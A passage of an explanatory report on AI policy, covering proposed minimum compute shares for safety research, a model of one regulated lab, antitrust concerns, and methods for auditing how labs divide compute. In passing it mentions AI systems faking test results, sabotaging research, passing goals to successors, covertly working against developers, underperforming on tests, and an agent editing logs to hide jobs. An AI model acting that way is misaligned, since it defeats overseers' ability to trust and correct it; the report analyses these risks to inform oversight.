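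The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent of compute, a share small enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to advance capability. The government would raise it to 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress. The publication requirement is meant to discourage cheating, since a company gains little from capability research it has to share with competitors.

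These minimums would reverse Anthropic's current priorities. In the first half of 2026, paying and free customers together accounted for at most about 34 percent of its compute spending, safety research for roughly 4 percent, and capability research and other internal work for at least about 62 percent. Under the full proposal, customers' share would double and safety's would grow sixfold, while capability research would keep less than a tenth of its current share. Safety researchers probably could not use six times as much compute well straight away, which is another reason to start with low minimums.

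A company could try to get around the customer minimum by selling its model's services to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

The group would apply strict limits from roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow companies sharply before then, but they all want to start practising now, especially with a minimum share for safety of 5 to 20 percent.

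Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. The nonprofits would then choose the experiments, so neither a company executive facing a launch date nor an AI allocator could drop an inconvenient project. But outside researchers may not have access to a company's unreleased models, which some of the most important experiments need.

### Limits on research models and on risk

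The AI Futures Project also describes three ways to slow AI development without a safety minimum. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the group sees as a stopgap. The government could enforce it by raising the customer minimum to 100 percent. Companies could still serve existing models, but they couldn't train new ones or run experiments, including most safety experiments.

Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This rule would set companies back a great deal if AI is improving very fast, but only a little if AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as the newest. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

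This limit reserves no compute for safety, and it could slow safety research. As agents do more of the work, a safety team restricted to old models has less capable agents to do it. The AI Futures Project would prefer exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, unless companies could exploit them too easily. It also suggests combining the limit with a minimum share of compute for safety.

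The AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger that each company's work creates, and no company could exceed, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies at that ceiling would together create a risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. The group admits that this is enormous and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

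A risk ceiling lets each company choose how to become safer. It might withdraw a model that tried to corrupt its successor, or choose a design that is less efficient but easier to monitor. But a company can often lower this month's risk without learning how to control next year's models, and the AI Futures Project concedes that a ceiling may do too little for long-term safety research. Executives under pressure tend to neglect that research too, so a risk ceiling doesn't remove the need for a compute floor.

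### A trigger, a third of the budget, and Amodei's principles

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose reallocating compute only after a warning. The government and companies would agree in advance on what would make automated research too dangerous. One possible sign is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If AI crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to safety work, or to serving customers and developing new applications.

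They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draw up guidelines on how to divide resources between capability and safety, including how to keep companies commercially viable during a reallocation. They do not recommend a safety share. They also suggest that the center could subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. These subsidies would be small, because the budget they recommend for the whole center starts at $84 million a year, and Anthropic alone probably uses around $700 million of safety compute a year.

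Under a conditional rule, companies give up no compute if the danger never appears, which should make the rule easier to pass. But it doesn't protect safety research until the threshold is crossed. OpenAI showed in July that a company can redirect chips within days, but researchers can't produce good experiments that quickly in a field companies have neglected for years.

According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger and unconditional commitment in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is probably much weaker than the AI Futures Project's 25 percent, despite the higher number, because the 25 percent is a share of all compute. If serving customers takes 70 percent of compute, 30 percent is left for research, and safety's 25 percent is five sixths of that. A company could also meet Bengio's target partly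 through salaries, or through work on ethical use that has little to do with controlling advanced AI.

The law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 has no compute floor either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists its five principles, and Mynavi News explains how each would work:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
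- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would keep to the 60-to-90-day speed limit on recursive self-improvement described earlier.
- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

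The last principle could do the most for safety research. If a company can't train its next model until it meets a safety standard, safety research becomes the quickest way to get ahead, and even an executive who cares only about winning has a reason to fund it. How much research they fund depends on how hard the standard is to meet. If a company can pass by improving its test scores, it will work on those and may do little research whose results nobody can yet measure.

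Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that two critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

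### A model of one regulated lab

All these proposals take compute away from a company's other uses. Gan asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research. The model for this question differs from the three-lab race described earlier, as it has a single lab and a regulator who can dictate how the lab divides its compute.

The model covers the period between Automated Coder and AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything, over which capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. The lab starts with the same shares as in the race model (50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety research and 45 percent customers), and its total compute doubles every six months. Capability grows at the rate

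φ(F)(xK)^ε

where K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. The exponent ε sets how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan uses ε = ½, so halving the research share slows progress to 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of its former pace. A lab that did this from the start would finish in 22 months instead of 18. It loses only four months because its compute keeps growing.

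Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S). With 5 percent of compute going to safety research, the lab learns enough in about eight months to halve the danger it would otherwise face. Half of this learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying the lab's deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

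Some of the danger grows with each month the lab runs a model of a given capability, and some comes from each step to a more capable model. Slower research means more months of exposure but the same number of steps, and it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. One is a service budget, which caps what customers lose through reduced service and longer waits for better models. In the main comparisons, they can lose up to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The other is a deadline that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

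### What the extra safety compute buys

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, as in the race model. The table shows how far the regulator can reduce it within the 11.5 percent service budget.

| Rule | Capability share | Safety share | Customer share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
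| Customers pay, most of it early | 50% | Over a third at first, 5% from halfway | The rest | 51% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

The last row assumes that customers could never use more than 45 percent of the lab's compute.

Safety compute does more good early because the knowledge it produces reduces all later danger. Customers also lose less, since the lab has fewer chips at the start and its models are less useful. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to about 14 percent.

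These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the model assumes that safety research is quite effective. It also assumes that the danger ends with the modelled period. In a test where the danger continued afterwards, the chance of catastrophe was 99 percent even under a rule that gave safety the extra compute.

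The model is also weak evidence about competitive pressure. Its one lab has no goals of its own and obeys the regulator perfectly. The deadline stands in for a rival, but it doesn't react to what the lab does. In the main cases, no rule delays anything by more than five and a half months, so the 12-month limit never affects the results. A regulator could use the model to help decide where to find compute, but not to predict whether a company would resist.

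### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from capability research reduces danger by about 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research finishes.

The better source therefore depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, they would get 95 percent of the lab's compute at the end of the period. They would lose a lot if that were delayed, so they would do better to give up some compute now. If they could never use more than their original 45 percent, they would lose much less from a delay, and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point is 63.5 percent. Customers should give up the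 compute if they could use more than that share after the period, and capability research should contribute if they could use less.

Anthropic's accounts may reverse the answer. Capability research loses less progress for each percentage point of compute it gives up when it starts with a larger share. Gan finds that if it starts with more than about 64 percent, it is the better source of extra safety compute, however much compute customers could use later. (The similarity to the 63.5 percent threshold is a coincidence.) Anthropic devoted at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to something other than paying customers, compared with at least 62 percent in 2025. Gan concludes from the 2026 figures that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

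This conclusion is less certain than it looks because the 73 percent includes free users, safety research and ordinary internal use. Subtracting free users and the estimated safety share leaves about 62 percent, just under the 64 percent that would settle the question, and that still includes some internal work unrelated to research. But the accounts give only an upper limit on what customers used, so capability research's true share could be above or below 64 percent.

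Other considerations favour taking the compute from capability research. If customers' demand is as the short-run estimates suggest, the harm to them rises quickly with each further cut in their service. A larger safety programme has the same effect, because it leaves customers with less compute, so each further cut harms them more. With a service budget six times as large, taking all the safety compute from customers would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 30 percent, and taking it from both customers and capability research would reduce it to 21 percent.

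### Losing revenue or losing the lead

Gan's regulator cares about customers and catastrophe, but an executive also cares about rivals. Taking compute from customers reduces revenue but doesn't delay the company's next model, while taking it from capability research doesn't affect current sales but reduces the company's lead.

Suppose Anthropic wanted to move 5 percent of its compute to safety research. Taking it from customers would cut the compute that serves them by about 15 percent. Taking it from capability research and other internal work would slow progress by about 4 percent, or 15 days a year. A company that fears being overtaken may well prefer to lose the sales. Gan thinks Anthropic already makes a similar choice, because it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and keeps chips in research that could serve more paying customers.

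The distinction holds only for the chips a company already has, because a company that gives up too many sales now will have less compute for research in a year or two. Gan's model doesn't include this effect, since the lab's total compute in the model grows at the same rate whatever the regulator decides.

A law that set only a safety minimum would let the company choose where to take the compute from. Many companies would probably take it from customers and continue capability research at full speed. The labs in Gan's race model also took compute from customers to speed up capability research. The AI Futures Project's customer minimum prevents this. If customers must get at least 70 percent of the compute, a larger safety share has to come out of capability research.

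The strongest reason to use a law for large reallocations of compute is that it binds every company, so none falls behind its rivals by complying. A company might meet a small safety minimum on its own by serving fewer customers, but it would be unlikely to cut capability research deeply unless its rivals had to do the same.

### Foreign rivals

A US law would not bind Chinese companies. Fist and colleagues warn that enforcing limits only at home could disadvantage American companies. Amodei has said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

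The AI Futures Project replies that American companies have time to spare. It puts their lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms, and slower American progress would give them less to copy. If China still came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. The group adds that racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government.

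Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to slow China. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) quotes him calling for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and better security for models. He supports three bills on chip and equipment controls.

This objection becomes more serious as the minimum safety share rises. With a 5 percent capability share, Gan's formula gives a finish after 33 months instead of 18. That 15-month delay is longer than the 12 months the model allows for a rival to catch up, so the full version of the AI Futures Project's proposal could use up the whole American lead. But the proposal's opening safety minimum of 5 percent is only slightly above Anthropic's estimated safety share today. If that were the only requirement, Anthropic would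 have to move about one percent of its compute to safety, which would delay it by a few days a year at most.

### Antitrust law

Companies could try to agree on a minimum among themselves, but US law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others, as a Lawfare article on safety collaboration explains. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow AI development could look like competitors restricting output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Another Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable step the industry could take for safety, and also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

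*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. But the closest official guidance, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, covers sharing technical information about threats and doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop products.

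The officials have good reason to be suspicious, especially of a pact that took compute from customers. If all the companies cut service together, prices would rise and revenue might barely fall, which is what a cartel tries to achieve. A pact that took the compute from capability research instead would avoid that problem but still limit innovation.

A law setting minimum shares largely answers the objection, because companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with one another. It also answers part of Ferguson's complaint, because a percentage requires less compute from a small company than from a large one, and Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The law would still favour large companies somewhat, because the cost of audits and paperwork doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size.

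### Misuse by governments

A government that can control how companies use their compute might use that power for its own ends. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic relax its safeguards, which shows that the worry is realistic. One of Fist and colleagues' five tests for any policy is that it should not create a regulator likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

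Fixed shares are harder for officials to abuse than most alternatives. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute minimum applies equally to every frontier company, so officials can't easily use it to punish one they dislike. A company could bribe an official to ignore a violation, but investigators would have a clear number to check. A risk ceiling is much easier to abuse because it relies on assessors' judgement, and nobody can prove that a harsh estimate was biased. Amodei's proposal to let the authorities block a model has a similar weakness, although he wants them to follow clear procedures.

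Even a fixed share leaves some room for abuse, because an official must still decide which projects count as safety research and could be stricter with one company than with another. Published decisions and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder.

### Safety work that advances capability

Because of capability spillover, a safety minimum could speed up the progress it was meant to slow. In estimating the effects of its 25 percent minimum, the AI Futures Project assumed that spillover would equal an extra 5 percent of compute for capability research, doubling the 5 percent the proposal allows. By Gan's formula, the lab would then finish in 28 months instead of 33, still 10 months later than at full speed.

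Spillover of this size makes the rule less effective but not useless. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the size of the spillover in advance. Gan tests fixed rules that a regulator has to choose before learning how safety research works. When safety work has no spillover, the best fixed rule is almost as good as one chosen with full knowledge, even if safety research turns out to be less productive than expected. With spillover, the best fixed rule can leave the risk about 6 percentage points higher than necessary, because the regulator could have required more safety research. This supports starting with a low minimum share and raising it as evidence comes in.

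### Slowing down at the wrong time

The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares because most of the extra time they provide comes early, while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. It would adjust the minimums as new capability measurements came in. Its nine-month rule for research models would also delay progress less at the start and more near the end.

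Gan's results favour acting early. The best rules in the model give safety most of its extra compute near the start and, when they slow capability research, usually do so early too. Disagreement about timing is mainly about how much more productive safety research will become. Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of safety work is worth the same throughout. Favouring safety over customers more towards the end than at the start could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

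Anthropic's automated researchers have shown that capable models can greatly speed up work on failures that benchmarks measure, so a threefold improvement is plausible there. It is less certain for problems whose answers nobody can yet score. The case for starting early is stronger for those problems, because people may need years to find out which methods work.

A law could improve on a constant share with a simple schedule. In Gan's model, a rule that changes only once reduces the chance of catastrophe to 52 percent, compared with 58 percent for constant shares and 51 percent for a rule with twelve stages. Under the one-change rule, safety gets about 26 percent of compute until the lab is three tenths of the way to the final level of capability, and 5 percent after that. Companies would have a reason to claim they had reached that point before they had, so somebody else would have to measure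 their progress.

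## Checking that safety compute is used for safety

A compute floor gives companies a reason to relabel capability projects as safety research, because moving chips to safety work would slow their progress and relabeling would not. If only honest companies moved chips, they would fall further behind. A floor that nobody could check would therefore systematically disadvantage more cautious labs, which *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) argues a policy should not do.

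### Research that serves both purposes

A company can relabel a project as safety research without lying. For example, training a coding agent to stop faking its test results makes it safer, because it deceives people less, and also a better product, because its code works. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and product benefits in this way. It thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two, partly because the company knows far more about its own projects.

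Anyone who measures safety compute therefore needs a rule for mixed work. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, however much it also helps safety. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's and would probably give the company a lower safety share than it published.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capability research than too little. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They make exceptions for narrowly defined safety work and product development, but would drop these exceptions if they proved too hard to judge. They would also ignore activities that need little compute, since mislabelling those makes little difference.

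Under the strict rule, a company would get no credit toward a safety floor for the coding agent, even though the project might be good safety research. It would get full credit for studying whether a future model might deceive its developers, if that work didn't improve any product. Executives under competitive pressure are most likely to neglect research that doesn't improve products, so the rule's bias toward it is partly useful. But the rule could also push safety researchers away from methods that also make models better.

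Anthropic already has to make this distinction during its 14-day wait, when safety researchers may use a new model but capability researchers may not.

### From job logs to a public report

Dean and Larsen designed their scheme, published in November 2026, to check limits on capability research. Its records could also help check whether safety research receives a required minimum of compute.

First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also stores the code and datasets, and identifies any agent that started the job and any jobs or agents the job started. For customer use, the log records whether the output is used in training. It also includes the text of the exchange, unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping it.

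Because a new chip does more work per hour than an old one, the company then converts all the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and adds them up. AI systems and people together sort the research jobs into those that advance capability and those that don't. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle.

In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute and other research takes 4 percent. They also count as capability the 2 percent that serves customers but produces output for training, for a total of 66 percent. The 4 percent covers any research with minimal effect on capability, so it isn't limited to safety research. A law that set a minimum share of compute for safety would need the disclosure to list safety research separately.

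The company would publish these shares about every two weeks, along with an explanation of the method, an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random so that a project using twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear.

This sample makes crude relabelling risky. If a fifth of the compute in the category is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But readers still have to recognise it from a description that the company wrote. If they recognise only one in ten mislabelled projects, the chance of catching at least one in a given report falls to about 45 percent.

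Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen expect the requirement to also make companies check themselves more carefully, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't publishing something false. Rivals would also have more reason to believe a company that said it was holding back.

### How a company could misreport

Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to establish both that the visible compute is doing what the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute, since a company can cheat on either.

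The most obvious way for a company to misreport visible compute is to label capability research as something else. It could also exaggerate how much compute its older chips provide. If safety teams mostly use old chips, a generous conversion ratio raises their reported share without giving them more compute, which is a good reason to publish the ratios. The company could also record a secret training run as downtime. In the example, idle chips account for 7 percent of compute, almost twice as much as all the research outside capability.

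Hidden compute may belong to somebody else. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data, or use a rival's publicly available model for some of its research, and neither would appear in its own logs of research jobs. Dean and Larsen count outside compute and misclassified research among the routes that worry them most, partly because a company can drift into them without intending to deceive anyone. They propose that each report explicitly state that the company is doing neither. They also warn that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

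Physical measurements can expose some of these tricks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a way to detect undeclared training from the electric current a chip draws. The method distinguishes training from inference and idling, so an auditor could use it to check that chips declared idle are idle. It can't separate safety research from capability research, because training a model to be more honest may draw the same current as training it to write better code.

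Auditors could also check a company's compute reports by testing its unreleased models, as the AI Futures Project wants them to do. The tests would show whether capability was growing faster than the reported compute could explain. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a company that cut capability research from 64 to 16 percent of its compute should advance half as fast. If it didn't slow at all, the auditor would have reason to look for mislabelled jobs, although a lucky discovery could also explain the result. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

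### What a six-point error would mean

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is their own estimate, not the result of a trial. They published the scheme quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

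How much an error of that size matters depends on the floor. If the 4 percent of compute that the example company uses for other research all goes to safety work, the company is one percentage point short of a floor of 5 percent of all compute and 21 points short of a 25 percent floor. The table assumes an error of 6 percentage points of all compute. For the higher floor, it uses the AI Futures Project's full proposal, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.

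| | 5% floor | 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the company must move or relabel | 1 point | 21 points |
| Part of the gap closed by relabelling 3 points | All of it | One seventh |
| Lowest true safety share if the company reports exactly the minimum | 0% | 19% |
| Capability share reported | 63% | 5% |
| True capability share in that case | 68% | 11% |

Under the low floor, a company could report full compliance and do no safety research. By Gan's formula, though, this deception would speed up its capability research by only about 4 percent.

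Under a high floor, a company could fake 6 of the 25 points and still do a great deal of safety research, but its capability research would have more than twice the compute it reported and go nearly 50 percent faster. An auditor enforcing a low floor should therefore focus on whether the declared safety projects are real, while one enforcing a high floor should worry more about small amounts of undeclared capability research.

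These figures also complicate the case for starting with a low floor, which is the easiest to meet on paper. The main benefit of a 5 percent floor may be practice at telling the two kinds of research apart.

### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project's publication requirement would mostly avoid the need to tell safety research from capability research, because a company would have to share any capability research disguised as safety research with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to confirm that the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging what each project was for.

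But publication also exposes the code and models that safety researchers use. Suppose a team wants to know whether the company's newest model hides its intentions from monitors. The most informative experiment uses that model and the company's current training code, but publishing the code would give rivals an advantage. The company may tell the team to use an older model instead. The team would then meet its quota with research that reveals less about the model that most needs study.

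As a compromise, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies always publish results, and publish code with a few exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any advance in capability was still published.

This still requires some of the judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary, since an auditor has to recognise a capability advance before insisting on its release. A company that published six months after a discovery could also use it privately until then. Even immediate publication removes only the advantage over rivals. If every company did disguised capability research and published it, they could all advance capabilities faster.

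The AI Futures Project thinks another approach is about as promising as its own. Safety research would stay private, and outside auditors would check that it was safety research. They would also estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its own leading models. If this spillover was large, the regulator would adjust the floor. Researchers could work on the newest models without revealing secrets, but the auditors would need more expertise and much deeper access.

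Companies give up little by publishing studies like Anthropic's test of automated safety researchers, which involved training small open models that anyone can download. Private auditing is better for experiments on unreleased models. A regulator could let companies meet most of a minimum safety-compute requirement through published research and reserve the auditors' time for the rest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

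Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor how it divides its compute. METR already had employee-level access at Anthropic in August, according to the AI Futures Project.

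On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. None of these tasks includes checking how OpenAI divides its compute.

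The access also seems to fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which employees Apollo's staff may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. An auditor under such terms could check the compute the company chose to show, but would struggle to rule out hidden compute.

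OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that may be true, but the programme falls short of Altman's stronger pledge. Thezvi still welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

Some of the terms would suit a compute audit. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A compute auditor with the same right could at least report that a company had refused to confirm a project's purpose.

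But the visits are short. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. If companies published their compute shares every two weeks, Transluce would be there for about three of the year's 26 reports. A company could keep its labels accurate only until the evaluators left.

### What the state laws require

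Three US states have passed laws on leading AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
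| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of the three is known to require a company to disclose its compute shares, or to set a minimum for safety research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies voluntarily include the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 makes them publish. They want it moved as soon as possible to documents where false figures carry real liability, such as financial reports, or required directly by regulation.

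The California framework is a reasonable start because SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following it. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that mislabelled a mixed project could often claim that excuse. The penalty is also at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's safety research probably spends that much on compute in about half a day, so the fine alone would not deter a large company from underfunding safety research.

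Companies also write their own frameworks and can leave compute out of them. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin says the compliance framework contains no binding rules on the models Anthropic uses internally. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

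Provisions for audits and whistleblower protection could still help. If a company put a compute floor in its framework, Illinois's auditors might have to check it, depending on how regulators define the audits. Whistleblower protection matters because employees know when a team has relabelled its work. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify companies' compute shares if the government harshly penalized cheating.

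### When AI systems sort the jobs

People can't read every log entry in a company with tens of thousands of agents. Dean and Larsen would use AI to sort many of the jobs, and the same model might design an experiment, run it and decide whether it counts as safety research. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

Even if nobody cheats, classification errors could make a floor on safety compute meaningless. Suppose a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for safety, and a classifier labels 98 percent of research compute correctly. The classifier mislabels about 1.3 points of capability research as safety and about 0.1 points of safety research as capability. It reports a safety share of 5.2 percent, so the company appears to meet a 5 percent floor, although about a quarter of the reported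 safety compute went to capability research. Setting the classifier to label doubtful jobs as capability research, as Westover and Sheffield's approach implies, would reduce this error.

Outside investigators face the same problem of volume. According to Mother Jones, the team that relied on AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

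AI auditors have one advantage over human ones because, as the AI Futures Project notes, people can shut down an AI system and erase its memory. An auditor's model could read a company's secret code, report only whether a job was labelled correctly, and then be deleted. A company might allow that more readily than it would show the code to a person who may later join a rival. The auditor should use a different model from the one that sorted the jobs, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

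People would still have to check the total number of chips. They should compare the log with purchase records, leases and electricity use, because an agent able to edit the log could hide a job from every later check. They would also have to write the rule for mixed work and settle disputed cases.

Checking the biggest safety projects by hand is practical because there can only be a few of them. At a company with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent floor protects 5,000, enough for at most ten projects that use 500 each. An expert could spend a day on each one, reading the code and raw results instead of an agent's summary. People could label a random sample of the smaller jobs themselves and compare their labels with the classifier's. They could also plant test jobs in the log and check whether the classifier labels them correctly.

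The best evidence of a project's purpose may come months later. Auditors could track whether the company used the results of declared safety research to train a more capable model. If it did, they could move the project's compute to the capability total and require the company to make up the missing safety hours in the next quarter.
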